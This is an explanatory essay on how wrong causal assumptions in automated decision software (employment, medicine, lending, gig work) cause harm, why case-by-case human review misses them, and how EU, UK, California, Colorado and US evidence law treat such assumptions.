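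Caseworkers make mistakes too, but different caseworkers make different ones, and some of these cancel out. The software makes the same mistake 10,000 times.

The software's predictions can look excellent while this happens. It predicts that 90% of participants who search intensively will find work, and 60% of the others, and both figures turn out exactly right. But the share who search intensively falls from 50% to 25%. A manager who noticed the fall might conclude that this year's jobseekers were less motivated.

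### Accurate predictions and harmful treatment

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts who will survive for six months, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

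In a hypothetical example of what happens to the model's accuracy, there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy makes no difference to those with slow-growing tumours.

| | Everybody treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: alive after six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive after six months | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Chance that the model ranks a survivor above a patient who died (ties count half) | 60% | 70% |

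A hospital assumes, without writing it down, that the patients who live longest also benefit most from treatment. Twenty more patients die, all among those its causal model had ranked lowest. These deaths make the model's predictions look better, so its score improves.

A model that helps patients can also appear to get worse. If doctors use its predictions to give a heart drug to high-risk patients and the drug works, fewer of these patients have heart attacks. The difference in outcomes between high-risk and low-risk patients shrinks, so the model appears less accurate. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

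Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if predicted risks match observed rates both before and after the hospital starts using the model, the model has made no difference to outcomes. Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one treatment, one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everybody or nobody. In simulations of that setting with treatment effects of ordinary size, some policies were harmful even though the model's score stayed the same or improved. A reviewer therefore cannot interpret a change in accuracy without knowing whom the hospital treated before it used the model.

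### Decisions that remove the evidence

Once the agency enrols everybody, it has no untrained jobseekers left to compare with the participants. If employment falls, it can't tell whether the course or the economy is responsible. If the model instead wrongly implies that the course harms people over 50, the software never enrols them, so the agency never gets the records that could correct the mistake.

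Past decisions can also bias the next version of a model. DoorDash usually raised pay when drivers were scarce, which is also when deliveries were slow. Feng and colleagues explain that a model fitted directly to records of these decisions would have shown that extra pay made deliveries worse. Software that acted on this estimate would have cut pay when the company needed more drivers.

DoorDash avoided the problem by experimenting. It offered some drivers a dollar more and others a dollar less, so the lower offers helped pay for the higher ones. It also varied the share of combined orders across places and times. Lyft uses bandit methods, which mostly choose the action that seems best but sometimes try another to keep learning. A small yearly lottery would let the agency keep learning too.

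Experiments don't remove every assumption from these systems. Feng and colleagues constrained their model so that it can never estimate that extra pay slows deliveries, because the unconstrained version produced a few such estimates that they considered implausible. Chen and colleagues require that spending more never reduces the predicted result, and that each further dollar achieves no more than the one before. These are sensible beliefs about incentives, but if one were false in some city, the model's estimates would not show it.

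The team at Uber also has to work with records in which, it says, the usual assumption of no hidden confounding is "nearly always false". While analysing budget recommendations already in use, the team found that when data from many cities and weeks were pooled, differences between weeks hid the differences between people who had received an incentive in an experiment and those who had not. The team corrected this by giving the model the week each record came from. Somebody who approved one city's budget at a time would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

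### Advice to a rejected applicant

Errors in a causal model can also lead to bad advice. When a bank rejects a loan application, the applicant may ask what to change before applying again. Researchers call this recourse. The answer depends on a causal model because changing one thing about a person often changes others.

Suppose a bank adds an applicant's income to twice their savings, both in thousands, and requires a total of at least 50. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 6 has a total of 42. The bank believes that each extra thousand of income adds 0.3 thousand to savings, so it advises the applicant to earn 5 thousand more. Savings should then rise to 7.5, and the total to 35 + 15 = 50. But if this applicant saves only 0.1 of each extra thousand, the total is 35 + 13 = 48, and the bank turns them down again. The bank's model correctly included an arrow from income to savings,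 but its equation overestimated how much this applicant would save.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that nobody can generally guarantee that advice on how to get a better decision will work without knowing the true equations, however much data they have. The exception is advice to make a change that affects nothing else in the model. Even an experiment would not be enough, because it measures average effects.

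They tested several ways of giving advice on simulated loan applicants, using seven variables such as education, income and savings. The table shows how often applicants who followed the advice would have got the loan, for three kinds of program the bank might use to decide.

| How the adviser estimates the equations | Linear formula | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One best guess, straight lines only | 19% | 80% | 94% |
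| One best guess, curves allowed | 41% | 87% | 92% |
| Average over many possible equations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% |

With the linear formula, most applicants who followed advice based on the single best guesses were not approved. That advice was the smallest change that seemed sufficient, so a slight error left people just short of approval. The methods in the last two rows allow a margin for error and therefore require larger changes. With the same formula, averaging over many equations required changes about 17% larger than the straight-line guess did, and the method based on similar people required changes about 54% larger.

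All these methods received the correct causal graph, with no hidden confounders. Karimi and colleagues call this the minimum for causal reasoning from observational data alone. If a bank's graph had an arrow wrong, even the cautious methods could give applicants advice that doesn't work. The bank should at least tell applicants how likely the advice is to work, and it could promise to approve anyone who follows it.

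### What a case reviewer can see

Having a person check each automated decision is the usual remedy for errors, but it can miss a mistake in the causal model. At the agency, a caseworker might open the file of someone who is not searching much for work. The software recommends the course and estimates a 60% chance of finding a job with it and 50% without it. The caseworker cannot tell from the file that an arrow in the causal model points the wrong way.

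The outcome doesn't reveal the model's error either. If the caseworker enrols all 20 clients, the agency's model implies that 15 will find work, but the true figure is 13.5 on average. Nobody could distinguish this difference from bad luck.

| Error | What one person's file shows | Where else it might appear |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong entry in the record | Often visible to someone who knows the person | In comparisons with other records |
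| A personal circumstance that the model lacks | Visible if the reviewer talks to the person | In reasons that recur across many reviewers' notes |
| An arrow in the wrong direction | Nothing | In the graph, and in the dates on which things changed |
| No comparison group left | Nothing | In counts of who did and didn't get a place |

Case reviewers also have trouble catching errors that are visible to them. Green reviewed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of public algorithms, by which he means case review, where a person exercises judgement at the moment of a particular decision. Some of the policies restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials can overrule the algorithm, and some ask for "meaningful" oversight. Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect.

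He cites two opposite failures. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed that its matches were right about three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Training and instructions to verify a system did not stop people from deferring to it. Explanations did not help them use predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more, so printing a causal graph beside each recommendation may achieve little.

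The evidence is mixed. Green mentions a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overruled many of the tool's errors. Much of the other evidence comes from experiments, some of which used online workers who lacked the knowledge and working conditions of real officials. Most of the research also concerns predictions of risk, so it does not directly measure how well people catch causal errors.

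When a caseworker overrules a bad recommendation, only that case improves. Green argues that if officials often have to overrule an algorithm, the agency should repair it or stop using it. He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and get public approval before they use it. His proposal is closer to model review, but it would catch a wrong arrow in the causal graph only if the written justification included the graph.

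### What college advisers knew that the software didn't

A study of college advisers gives a more favourable picture of people who handle individual cases. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined records from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which 520 students received intensive advising supported by software that flagged students at risk, and 517 received ordinary advising. After six years, significantly more students in the intensive group had graduated.

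The researchers wanted to know whether advisers used information that the software lacked. Advisers had recorded what they did at each meeting, choosing from a list of 20 actions, such as correcting a student's schedule. The researchers paired students whose administrative records were nearly identical, then swapped the advisers' actions at random within the pairs. If the real actions were more closely related to later results than the swapped ones, either the actions had affected the results or the advisers had known something not in the records.

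Five of the 20 types of action passed this test. They accounted for 5,615 of the 8,385 actions that advisers took (67%), and Schechtman and colleagues call these "potentially expertly targeted". The 67% includes routine uses of the five, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of the advisers' choices were expert. One of the five was recommending a schedule, which advisers did for most students. Students who ask about next term's schedule probably already intend to come back, which could explain why this action was associated with staying enrolled.

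The advisers' notes are better evidence. One adviser arranged a student's classes close together because a health condition made walking difficult. Another let a student postpone a mathematics course after hearing how the student planned to make it up. No administrative record contained these facts.

Three of the five actions were associated with worse grades, probably because advisers took them when they saw a student in trouble. The data alone can't rule out that the actions did harm. What advisers learn in conversation is a hidden confounder for any causal model later built from the same records, because it affects both their actions and the students' results. The better advisers are at spotting trouble, the more harmful their help will seem, and software trained on the records might stop offering it.

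Notes from case reviews can help prevent this. In the notes, researchers found 166 reasons why advisers had asked students to make an appointment, and 109 of those reasons concerned low engagement, such as missed meetings. Engagement plausibly affects grades too, so someone reviewing the model who read the notes together would have a strong candidate for a missing variable. The agency could ask caseworkers to give a reason whenever they overrule the software and have someone read all the reasons every few months.

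The study can't show whether advisers corrected the software's mistakes, because the risk scores were no longer available. The favourable result may also depend on having enough time and staff. Each adviser in the programme had about 150 students, half the university's usual number. None of the ten other institutions in the trial achieved the same gains, and many of them struggled to keep enough advisers.

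### Who answers for the assumptions?

Green also objects that case review shifts the blame for bad decisions. Agency leaders choose the algorithm and decide how staff will use it, but when a decision goes wrong, the official who approved it appears responsible, even if that official had only a few minutes to review the case and no access to the model.

Courts can also place too much weight on a person's involvement in a decision. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if scores may only confirm what judges would have decided anyway, there is no reason to use them.

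Model review could shift blame in the same way. Suppose the agency asks a caseworker to sign a statement that the graph contains every common cause of enrolment and employment. Nobody can know this. If motivation later turns out to be a hidden confounder, the signature makes the caseworker look careless, even though the caseworker could not have checked the claim and managers decided to act on it.

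A signature should therefore cover only what the person could know. The caseworker can confirm how one office assigned places in a given year. The analyst can confirm that the program matches the graph and report how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the decision. Whoever decides to use the model should sign for the remaining assumptions, because that person can also refuse to use it. A caseworker who knew that the office favoured motivated people but didn't say so would still bear some blame.

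A signature also goes out of date if the office changes how it chooses people, because the caseworker's statement does not describe the new records. The agency should then ask again.

### The case for letting the model act

When people decide without a model, their unwritten assumptions can vary from office to office, whereas someone can at least correct a model's consistent error in one place. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, although other algorithms in public use have had high error rates. According to Chen and colleagues, Uber's spreadsheets lacked a clear objective, and their performance was hard to measure.

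Reviewing every decision would also be slow. If a person spent one minute on each of DoorDash's half a million combinations of place and time, a single round of decisions would take over 8,000 hours. The company reports that its system shortened delivery times and reduced costs in several randomised tests. An error in peak pay typically costs a few dollars for one evening and can be corrected the next day, whereas a patient who misses radiotherapy may not get another chance to have it.

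Automation could be worthwhile at the agency even with an unreviewed graph. Suppose that only the confounder and mediator graphs are possible, and ignore the cost of places.

| | Search effort is a confounder | Search effort is a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers enrol half, as before | 7,000 jobs | 7,000 jobs |
| Software enrols everybody | 7,500 | 6,750 |
| Agency finds out which graph is right, then enrols everybody or nobody | 7,500 | 7,250 |

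The software gains 500 jobs if its graph is right and loses 250 if it is wrong, so on average it does better than the caseworkers as long as the graph has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. An agency that kept the old process until it was certain of the graph could do more harm than one that took the risk.

But if the two graphs are equally likely, finding out which is right before switching the software on would add another 250 jobs a year on average. The agency might need only a few conversations with caseworkers and the dates when search effort changed. Having caseworkers approve all 10,000 recommendations would take far more time, and if they judged each one by its file, they would probably approve the same mistake.

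## What does the law require when a causal model decides without human review?

Most laws on automated decisions apply to individual decisions. They may entitle a person to an explanation or to a review of their case by a person, but few require anyone to examine the assumptions behind the decision. The employment agency could comply with such a law by having caseworkers review individual files, without ever asking them to check the direction of an arrow in its graph.

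For example, suppose software assigns scarce places on the course without a caseworker. The records on people over 50 have the same percentages as the original table. The developers assumed that the course changed how hard people searched, so the software compares participants with non-participants without adjusting for search effort. It estimates that the course lowers the employment rate of people over 50 by 5 points and refuses them all, including a woman of 52. In fact, search effort was a confounder, because caseworkers had mostly enrolled people who were not searching much. The course would have raised the rate by 10 points.

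### The right to a decision by a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person consents, or a law authorises it. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that organisations need safeguards even under these exceptions, and that for contract and consent the safeguards explicitly include a chance to contest the decision with a human being. A public agency would be most likely to use the exception for authorisation by law, which doesn't explicitly include that chance. The woman's right to contest her refusal would then depend on the safeguards in the law that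 authorised the software.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The change would let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The article by Mills & Reeve, from November 2026, still describes the original rule.

Uber received the largest fine so far under Article 22, for automated decisions about its drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that software suspended drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, it closed the account permanently. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers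 enough about them. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) dates the announcement to 21 August 2026.

Uber has appealed. A spokesperson said the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The French regulator, CNIL, which passed on the drivers' complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions (*Automated decisions*, 2026).

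Uber broke the law by leaving out human review and by failing to provide required information. Its rule also made the causal assumption that low ratings result from bad driving, when some passengers may give low ratings because they dislike a driver's accent. The fine did not depend on whether this assumption was true. Uber could have kept the assumption and satisfied Article 22 if someone with the power to overrule the software had properly considered each driver's file.

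An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by buying its scores from another company. The EU's Court of Justice decided this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her only in general terms how it calculated scores and kept the weights secret. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. So if a contractor estimated the effect of the course for each jobseeker and caseworkers nearly always followed the estimate, the contractor itself would be making automated decisions.

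The United Kingdom relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies can now rely on their legitimate interests to justify many automated decisions. Mills & Reeve contrast this with the EU's narrower list of justifications. Companies still have to tell people about the decision, let them contest it and offer a human review. A decision counts as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far it relies on profiling when they judge whether human involvement is meaningful. As in the EU, the safeguards concern the decision about one person.

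### What the agency would have to explain

The GDPR also gives people subject to automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the "logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 (C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*), in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment was unfavourable. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be.

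The agency could give the woman an explanation of that last kind by telling her, "If you had been 49, we would have offered you a place." This would be accurate but nearly useless to her. It describes what the software would have done with a different age, so it would be accurate even if the arrow between search effort and the programme pointed the wrong way.

To challenge the arrow, she would need to know how the agency got its estimate of −5 points. The explanation could also fit in a sentence: "We compared people over 50 who took the course with those who did not, without adjusting for how hard they were looking for work." A labour economist who read that would quickly ask whether caseworkers had enrolled people who weren't looking for work.

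It isn't clear that the Court's judgment entitles her to the second sentence. The choice of comparison could be one of the "principles actually applied", but the Court was describing how a company used the customer's own data, and the agency's mistake lies in how it interpreted other people's records. Reading the judgment to cover the choice of comparison seems better, because without the second sentence she can't judge whether the estimate applied to her is sound. Until a court adopts that reading, the agency can probably defend an explanation that omits the sentence.

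Even with the second sentence, she would have trouble proving her case, because she knows how hard she searched but not how caseworkers chose earlier participants. If a caseworker reconsidered her file and gave her a place, the agency could still leave the graph unchanged and keep refusing everybody else over 50.

### What counts as human involvement?

Several laws now describe what a person must do before a decision counts as human or as properly reviewed. The shortest definition is a three-part test in the California privacy regulator's regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets more conditions.

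| Rule | What the person must do or be able to do |
|---|---|
| California's privacy regulations | Know how to interpret and use the output; analyse it together with any other relevant information; have the authority to change the decision |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it; consider the available primary evidence; not follow the output by default; have enough information to understand its purpose, limitations, types of input and principal factors |
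| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Understand what the system can and can't do; watch for faults and for the tendency to trust it too much; interpret the output correctly; be able to disregard, reverse or stop it |

A conscientious caseworker could do nearly everything in the table and still miss the wrong arrow, because nothing in the woman's file would reveal it. The requirement most likely to help is that the reviewer understand or interpret the output. A caseworker who takes "−5 points" as a fact about the course, without knowing that it depends on when search effort changed, arguably can't interpret it. But none of the three rules explicitly requires a reviewer to know the model's causal assumptions, so an agency could train its staff to read the number without teaching them the reasons for it.

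Law firms warn against a purely formal review. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* says routinely approving the software's recommendation is unlikely to satisfy Article 22. It advises organisations to give reviewers enough information, authority and ability to depart from the recommendation. This advice addresses reviewers' independence from the software, which is separate from whether they can see its assumptions.

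People who are refused can also learn less about the decision when a human is involved. California's privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, so a business doesn't have to give notice or explain the technology's logic under them if someone passes the three-part test for every decision. Article 22 and the right to an explanation that depends on it work similarly. The woman could therefore learn less if a caseworker seriously considered her file but relied on the wrong estimate than if software alone had refused her.

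Other laws avoid this by covering software that only influences a decision. Colorado's law applies if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The *Automated Decision-Making* article notes that software can count as high-risk under the AI Act even when a human formally makes the final decision.

The three rules also differ in whom they cover. California's regulations apply to businesses, so they wouldn't bind a public employment agency. Colorado's law covers education opportunities, essential government services and public benefits, but places its duties on persons "doing business in Colorado". It would more easily cover a private company running the course for the agency than the agency itself.

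### "Assumptions" in California's law on dismissals

Another California law explicitly mentions assumptions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses" Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. National Law Review (2026) says the act bars employers from using a system if a human reviewer cannot "independently verify or corroborate" its output, which can include "assumptions". If that reading were correct, the act might require someone to verify the arrows in an employer's causal graph.

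The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, requires much less.

- It covers decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. It doesn't cover hiring, and it wouldn't help a jobseeker who wants a place on a course.
- An employer may not rely on software alone for such a decision. If it relies primarily on the software, it must have a person corroborate the decision.
- If the person can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
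- "Output" includes assumptions *generated by* the system. An arrow that an analyst drew while building the software is not something the software generated.
- The words "independently verify" don't appear.

The definition might cover a machine-generated assumption, such as a causal arrow that a discovery program found in the data or a language model suggested. An employer could object that the output it relied on to dismiss somebody was the final recommendation, and that the arrow was only an input to it. Nobody has tested this argument because the law isn't yet in force.

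The corroboration requirement is also weak because the reviewer may use the same data the software used. Suppose the agency uses software to judge its own caseworkers. For one caseworker, 80% of clients aren't searching much for work, compared with half of all jobseekers. None of her clients takes the course. Based on the original table, 56% of them find work (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50%), while the average for jobseekers who don't take the course is 65%. Software that leaves out search effort would attribute the 9-point gap to her and might recommend dismissing her.

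A reviewer could look up the employee's clients, confirm that exactly 56% found work, and consider the output corroborated. A reviewer who asked her colleagues would probably learn that she takes the hardest cases, and could then conclude that the output was misleading, in which case the employer would have to drop it. The statute lists supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, employees' work, peer reviews and witness interviews as possible evidence, but doesn't require the reviewer to use any of them. The review can therefore reveal a missing confounder, but whether it does depends on who conducts it.

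Earlier drafts of SB 947 were stricter. One required the employer to tell a dismissed worker that a reviewer had conducted "an independent investigation" and compiled evidence, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators also removed workers' rights to sue for damages and to get a copy of the last 12 months of data. Employees can now ask for a meaningful description of their data. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a penalty of $500 per violation.

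One surviving provision helps employees considerably. Once somebody shows that an employer used such software in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. To prove either, it would need a record of what the reviewer checked, and a record containing only the 56% would seem like weak evidence.

### Colorado's law and the lawsuit against its predecessor

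Senate Bill 26-189 requires developers to tell the organisations that use their software about its intended uses, the categories of data they trained it on and its known limitations, including circumstances in which nobody should use it. A developer who knew that the estimate of −5 depended on an unconfirmed arrow should arguably list that as a limitation. But a developer who never thought about the arrow has no *known* limitation to disclose, so the duty is least useful when nobody has examined the assumptions.

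If the law covered the woman's refusal, she would receive within 30 days a plain description of the decision and the software's role in it. She could then ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. She could have a wrong date of birth corrected, but not the estimate, because the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction. She could also ask for a human review, which the organisation must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

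She couldn't sue under this law either, because only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure requirements and consumer rights, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to correct the violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work in the first year, expecting it to take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Existing rights under discrimination law remain, and an organisation can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing out that it complied with the rules on automated decisions.

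Colorado's original law, passed in 2024, came closer to model review. It would have required organisations to carry out annual impact assessments and reviews of high-risk systems, and to use reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination" (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026)). An annual assessment wouldn't necessarily have included a causal graph, but someone would have had to look at the whole system. The new law contains neither requirement.

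The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 law before it took effect. It argued, among other things, that the law would violate the right to free speech by forcing it to change its chatbot's output and make disclosures. The US Justice Department joined the case and argued that the law encouraged discrimination because it exempted efforts to increase diversity. On 27 April, a federal magistrate judge recorded an agreement that the attorney general would not enforce the law until after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction (Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026)).

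Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, but Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the agreement to delay enforcement extends to any replacement law. xAI has until 28 days after the attorney general adopts the detailed rules to request its injunction. The new law omits the duty about discrimination that xAI and the Justice Department attacked most directly. The objection to compelled disclosure could survive, and it would matter for any American law that required companies to publish a model's assumptions.

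Colorado's draft rules may still change what reviewers have to know. The state's attorney general published the draft on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Colorado Department of Law, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). It proposes standards for meaningful human review and for what organisations must disclose after an unfavourable decision, according to Byte Back (2026). The attorney general could use those standards to clarify that the "material limitations" a reviewer must understand include assumptions nobody has been able to test.

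### Assumptions in the EU's AI Act

Of the laws discussed here, only the AI Act explicitly requires developers to write down their own assumptions, and it does so only for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The list includes software that decides who gets into vocational training or who is eligible for essential public services, so it probably covers the agency's software. The duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027. A simple calculation with a table of averages might not count as an AI system, but the GDPR applies to automated decisions however simple the method.

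Article 10, on data, requires developers to manage the "formulation of assumptions", particularly about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. Annex IV, on technical documentation, requires them to describe the main design choices, with their rationale and the assumptions made. The agency's developers would therefore have good reason to write down that they treated search effort as a result of the programme, and why.

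However, developers assess their own compliance for most systems in Annex III, including this one. Regulators can ask for the documents, but no outsider has to read the documented assumptions before the system goes into use. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but software with a wrong arrow in its causal diagram can still predict outcomes very well. A developer could therefore document a false assumption carefully and pass all of these checks.

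The people who use the system and those it affects are entitled to less. Under Article 13, developers must give users instructions that explain the system's capabilities and limitations and help them interpret its output. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For the woman, the main element could be her age, so she might receive only the sentence about being 49, even if the agency's documents contain the arrow and the reason for it.

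She could still complain to a regulator. If the regulator asked for the technical documentation, its staff could compare the developers' reasons with what caseworkers remember about how they chose participants. This is the most direct way under any of these laws for a complaint to get the arrow checked, but the regulator would need time and someone on staff who knows that changing an arrow's direction can reverse the answer.

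### Challenging the estimate in court

Discrimination law gives the woman a better chance, because a court would have to consider whether the agency's causal claim is true. An EU directive (2000/78/EC) bans age discrimination in access to vocational training. Organisations may treat people differently because of age only if they have a legitimate aim and their means are appropriate and necessary. The agency might say that it wanted to give scarce places to people who would benefit, but it would then have to defend the estimate that people over 50 don't benefit.

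She could ask for evidence of how the agency reached that estimate, and call as a witness a caseworker who remembers enrolling people because they weren't looking for work. Her own file would hardly matter. If she won, the agency would have to stop refusing everybody over 50, so her claim could correct the model for all of them. She can bring this claim only because the software used her age. Someone refused because of a wrong arrow involving caseload or an intake questionnaire might have no discrimination claim.

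In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs whether an expert may present such an estimate. Since an amendment in December 2023, the side that calls the expert has to show that each of the following is more likely than not:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
2. The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
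4. The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

An economist who presented the agency's −5 could easily meet the third condition, since comparing two groups is an ordinary method. The second and fourth conditions depend on the arrow. An economist who had never asked how caseworkers chose participants would have little basis for leaving out search effort. The economist would also have to submit a written report giving the reasons for each opinion and the data considered, and answer the other side's questions about it.

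In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), a case about racial differences in pay at a North Carolina public service, the Supreme Court held that leaving variables out of an analysis normally affects how much weight it deserves, not whether a court may hear it. The committee that drafted the 2023 amendment was stricter about experts in general, and criticised courts that had treated the sufficiency of an expert's basis as a question of weight alone.

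Each position makes sense for a different kind of mistake. If caseworkers disagree about whether search effort came first, the court should hear both estimates and the evidence for each, as the judge did when two economists disagreed about Harvard's personal rating. Excluding one estimate would hide the disagreement. But if an expert assumed the direction of an arrow that a few conversations could have settled, a jury has little reason to hear the resulting estimate.

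Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a lawyer might try to avoid it by submitting the software's output without one. Under the proposed Rule 707, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four conditions if they would have applied to a human witness giving the same evidence. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. The rule would also need approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress could block it. On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

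One objection to Rule 707 is that it might encourage lawyers to offer machine output without an expert, because they would now have a recognised way to do it. If they did this with a causal estimate, the court would lose the chance to ask an expert why the developers thought that search effort came second.

### Secrecy, cost and delay

Companies object that if they explain their models, competitors can copy them. Legislators have mostly accepted this objection. Colorado's definition of meaningful review doesn't require access to source code, model weights or other trade secrets, and an organisation may withhold trade secrets from a person it has refused, if it tells them it is doing so. California's privacy regulations also protect trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice instead required a company that claims secrecy to show the disputed information to the regulator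 or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The court also held that national law can't, as a general rule, exclude trade secrets from the right to an explanation.

The Court's approach suits causal assumptions well. A regulator's expert could read the whole graph confidentially and tell the woman only whether the reasons for the important arrows are sound. Many assumptions would also be of little use to a competitor. For example, the assumption that search effort results from the programme is a claim about jobseekers, and knowing it would not let anybody rebuild the software. The claim of secrecy is more convincing for a system like Uber's budget model, where the list of things that influence drivers may come from years of expensive experiments.

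Disclosure can also let people manipulate the system. If jobseekers learned that the agency gave places to those who reported little search effort, some would report less of it, and the records would no longer measure search effort as the graph requires. This risk is a reason to be careful about publishing how each answer affects a person's chances. It is a weaker reason to hide the direction of an arrow from the public, and it is no reason to hide it from a reviewer inside the agency.

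Cost is the usual argument for limiting human review, and the reason for qualifications such as "commercially reasonable". If the agency refused 2,000 people a year and a caseworker spent half an hour on each file, the reviews would take 1,000 hours. If ten people each spent two working days reviewing the causal graph, that would take 160 hours. Requiring a review of the model therefore need not cost more than requiring a review of each refusal. Individual reviews would still be needed, because the graph doesn't show errors in a person's record. A small company that bought its software might not be able to examine the graph, so the duty to review it would have to fall on the developer.

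Delaying decisions for human review can also harm people. A jobseeker who waits three months for a panel to approve a model may lose more than one who gets a slightly worse decision today. Legislators could exempt decisions that are cheap and easy to reverse, or let organisations use the model on a small group while the review continues.

Enforcement after the fact is even slower. The CNIL received the Uber drivers' complaint in 2020, and the Dutch authority decided on the fine in August 2026, by which time Uber had stopped the practice. If the woman's complaint took as long, she would be 58 by the decision, and the agency would have refused jobseekers over 50 for six years.
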